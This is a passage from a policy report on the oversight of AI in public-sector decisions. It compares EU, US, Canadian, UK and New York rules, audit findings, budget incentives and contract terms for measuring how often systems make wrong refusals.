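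| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments | The public | Departments must monitor outcomes and publish information on effectiveness |
| UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Central government departments and some other public bodies | The public | A record can describe how the tool performed in tests |

### European duties that start in 2027

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who qualifies for benefits, or if schools use them to grade students. A supplier can claim an exemption for a system that only does preparatory work, which might cover a tool that summarises files.

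Article 26 of the Act, in the European Commission's text, requires an office that uses a high-risk system to assign competent people to oversee it and to monitor it according to the supplier's instructions. The office must also tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must stop using the system and inform the supplier and the regulator. An office that never checks its decisions is unlikely to learn of a risk, so this duty gives it little incentive to check.

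The office must keep the system's logs for at least six months if it controls them. Officials in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan took about two to five years to stop or admit their failures. An office that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted most of the evidence by then.

Article 27 also requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. Private companies that provide public services, such as education, healthcare and social services (Recital 96), have the same duty. The assessment describes how and how often the organization will use the system, whom it may affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it, and what the organization will do if something goes wrong. The organization sends the assessment to the regulator as a completed questionnaire. It must update the assessment if any of this changes,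 but it doesn't have to report what happened to the people affected.

Suppliers have a duty closer to measurement, since Article 72 requires them to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform for as long as the systems are in use. Some of this data may come from the offices that use the systems, so if those offices never learn which refusals were wrong, the supplier will have little to analyse.

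Most of these duties do not apply yet, so there is no record of compliance with them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for benefits and education systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Systems in use before then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but public authorities must bring theirs into compliance by 2 August 2030. The same amendments let offices process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, under strict conditions to look for bias, but this permission explicitly creates no obligation to look for it.

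### American duties already in force

OMB's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 set out seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. An agency must test the system before launch, write an impact assessment, monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer review and appeals, and invite feedback.

In the impact assessment, the agency must compare the system's expected benefits with the existing process. It can support the comparison with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis", so a well-written argument may be enough without measurements. After launch, the agency must continue testing and human review only "where feasible". The assessment's independent reviewer must not have helped develop the system, but works for the same agency.

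Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The memorandum also excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so none of the seven practices would apply to a federal system that averaged incomes as Robodebt did.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the practices or stop using the systems. FedScoop's *OMB’s AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* reports that some, including NASA and the Labor Department, met the requirements, while others were still working on them and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. Some agencies reclassified systems so that the requirements no longer applied. That can be legitimate, but it means that whether the requirements apply depends heavily on an agency's own judgement. OMB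 presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for hiring decisions, but the government's personnel office has advised that tools that help evaluate applicants are probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

A later White House memo requires suppliers to provide model and system cards, benchmark scores and user guides, according to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. These documents can help an agency compare products, but they don't show how often a system wrongly refuses the agency's claimants.

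Some uses of AI may leave no official record. National Archives guidance exempts AI used for "personal convenience" from recordkeeping rules, according to *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026). If a caseworker decided that a chatbot's summary of a claimant's file was only for her own convenience, an auditor might never learn that the summary existed.

### Canada and the United Kingdom

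Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they use an automated system to make or support decisions about people. The score places the system in one of four impact levels, and higher levels have stricter requirements, such as outside review and a human final decision. Departments must publish the assessment, monitor the system's outcomes on a schedule, and publish information on how effectively it meets the programme's objectives. This is the most direct requirement to report results in any of the four sets of rules, but a department could meet it by reporting processing times, because the directive doesn't define effectiveness as correct decisions or better lives.

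The UK's transparency records describe what a tool does, who is responsible for it, what data it uses and how it influences decisions, but they do not have to show whether the tool's decisions were right. Claimants' lawyers can use the records to learn about systems they would not otherwise have known about. A parliamentary committee found that central departments had published only 33 records by January 2025, although publication had been mandatory for them since the previous year.

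Relins and Birks explain why documents used to be better evidence than they are now. To build an older system for a single task, developers had to collect examples with known answers, so they usually measured its error rate too. An office can now create a new use for a language model by writing a prompt, without collecting such examples. Measuring accuracy is then optional, and the office may answer a form's question about accuracy with a description instead of a figure.

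### What public auditors found

Dutch officials had more reason than most to check their algorithms after the childcare benefits scandal. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that only three met its basic requirements. Two years later it surveyed government bodies, which reported 433 AI systems. They had not assessed the risks of more than half of these, and only 5 per cent were in the public register. For about a third of the systems in use, they did not know whether the system was meeting expectations.

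In the United States, GAO reported in 2023 that 15 of the 20 agencies with AI inventories had submitted incomplete or inaccurate information. In 2025, the agencies GAO selected for a review of generative AI were still writing their policies while the federal requirements changed. Agencies also had to publish plans in September 2025 for complying with M-25-21, but FedScoop could find only about 20 after the deadline.

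A state audit found that New York City relied on its agencies to report which AI tools they used, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A city spokesman replied that the latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That may be progress in disclosure, but the number of tools doesn't measure how they affect people.

### New York's hiring law

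Since July 2023, New York City has also required private employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. The audit compares how often the tool favours applicants of different races and sexes, but does not test whether the tool picks good employees.

Researchers at Cornell and elsewhere checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* attributes the low figure partly to employers' discretion to decide whether the law covers them. The original proposal covered most automated hiring tools, but the final version covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions. Many employers also lacked data on applicants' race and sex.

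The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have used them in ways the law did not cover. Because none of the 373 published anything, an outsider could not tell which ones were ignoring the law.

The city department that enforces the law relied mainly on complaints, but a rejected applicant rarely knows that a program ranked her. In December 2025 the state comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The department has agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local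 Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

Federal agencies and European suppliers similarly judge whether their own systems are high-impact or high-risk. New York's experience suggests that a regulator needs to check the organisations that claim such a duty doesn't cover them. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) now requires a different kind of evidence, a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees.

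### Why an agency may prefer not to know

An agency can comply with most of these rules without measuring outcomes, and cost is one of several reasons not to go further. The renewal trial described earlier would take about four years of one person's work, and the money would come from the budget that also pays the staff who process claims.

An agency that measures its mistakes looks worse than one that does not. American states know how often they mishandle food assistance refusals because federal rules require them to check. An agency that makes worse decisions but does not audit them has no error rate for journalists to report.

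An AI system's savings and the costs of its errors also tend to fall in different budgets. Suppose that in one year a system saves a city benefits office $400,000 in staff time but wrongly refuses 300 people, 60 of whom lose their homes. If the city's housing department spends $8,000 on shelter for each of those 60, it pays $480,000. The office reports a saving, but the city is $80,000 worse off, before counting the harm to the people refused. If the office spent $100,000 on an outcome study, it would mostly learn about costs that another department pays.

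Suppliers often hold the information an agency would need. Under M-25-21, an agency without access to the model can send test data to the supplier and receive the results, so the supplier tests its own product.

The officials who check AI systems may also be responsible for their adoption. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) redefines chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates", yet these officers also decide on waivers. US state officials feel similar pressure, and too many accept claims about AI's benefits at face value, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026).

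### Contract terms that would make checking possible

Agencies can use contracts to obtain much of what the law does not give them. M-25-21 encourages agencies to test purchased AI in real-world conditions, make sure suppliers have not trained on the test data, and consider contract terms on monitoring, but it leaves most of the details to the agencies. The amended EU Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to have a written agreement on information and technical access with the company that provides its AI model, but does not require a similar agreement with the office that buys the system.

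| Contract term | What it would allow |
|---|---|
| Full logs, kept until the last date for appeals and audits | Checking which pages the system opened |
| The right to plant test cases without warning | Testing the system when the supplier does not know which cases are tests |
| Notice of every model change, and access to the old version | Replaying past cases before the switch |
| A ban on training with the agency's test cases | Using the same cases more than once |
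| The right to hire an outside auditor and publish the findings | Sharing results with other buyers |

The agency can also tie payment to errors that someone independent has measured. WISeR's rules cut a contractor's fee by at most a tenth for a low quality score, which more refusals could make up for. A stronger contract would charge the supplier for each wrong decision that auditors find. The charge would deter careless work if:

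share of cases audited × share of errors auditors recognise × extra errors per case × charge > saving per case

Suppose a supplier saves 20 cents per file by having its system read less, and this makes an extra 5 per cent of decisions wrong. If auditors check 1 per cent of cases at random and recognise 80 per cent of the errors in them, they find 8 of every thousand errors. To outweigh the saving, the charge must therefore exceed $500 per error found, or $4 for each error in the whole caseload.

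The payments would vary by chance. If 5 per cent of 100,000 decisions were wrong, auditors would find about 40 errors on average, but could easily find 28 or 52. Suppliers would probably raise their prices to cover this risk. The charge must apply to wrong approvals as well as wrong refusals, or the supplier could avoid it by approving nearly everyone. Auditors should gain nothing from a low error rate, as the American food assistance audits showed.

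Such a charge gives the supplier a reason to look for a model's tendencies, though it cannot correct them directly. A small council may lack the bargaining power to obtain these terms, so a national purchasing body might have to negotiate them for everyone.

### The case against more duties

Many officials think agencies already have too many requirements. When the White House (2025) announced the new federal policies, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". EU lawmakers also concluded that complying with their AI rules was more burdensome than they had expected.

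Delaying a tool can also hurt the people it is meant to help. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two projects for children in a large public school system. One estimates young children's body measurements from photographs to identify those who may need a health referral. The team collected data and built an early model within two months, but needed more than six further months to extend data collection to other schools because it had to negotiate approval and access at each site. The other project, which analyses recordings of children reading aloud for signs of learning difficulties, remains a limited pilot.

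But some of the waiting produced useful evidence. The first model needed photographs from a wider range of schools, and reviewers asked the second team to compare its tool with existing screening. They also asked who would help a child the tool flagged. Without an answer, deploying the tool faster might have flagged more children without getting them any more help. There is a stronger case for cutting repeated permissions that add no new information.

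The objection about paperwork applies most clearly to duties that an agency can meet by writing documents. An impact assessment may take weeks and still not reveal one wrong refusal, whereas expert reviews of 299 decisions would probably reveal a problem that affects 1 per cent of them. A government worried about the burden could shorten the forms for agencies that publish the results of an independent sample.

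The Federation of American Scientists warns that agencies with few resources, including some whose tools most affect poor people, may struggle to build safeguards that richer agencies can afford. Small agencies that use the same version of a system with the same instructions could share one audit if their cases are similar.
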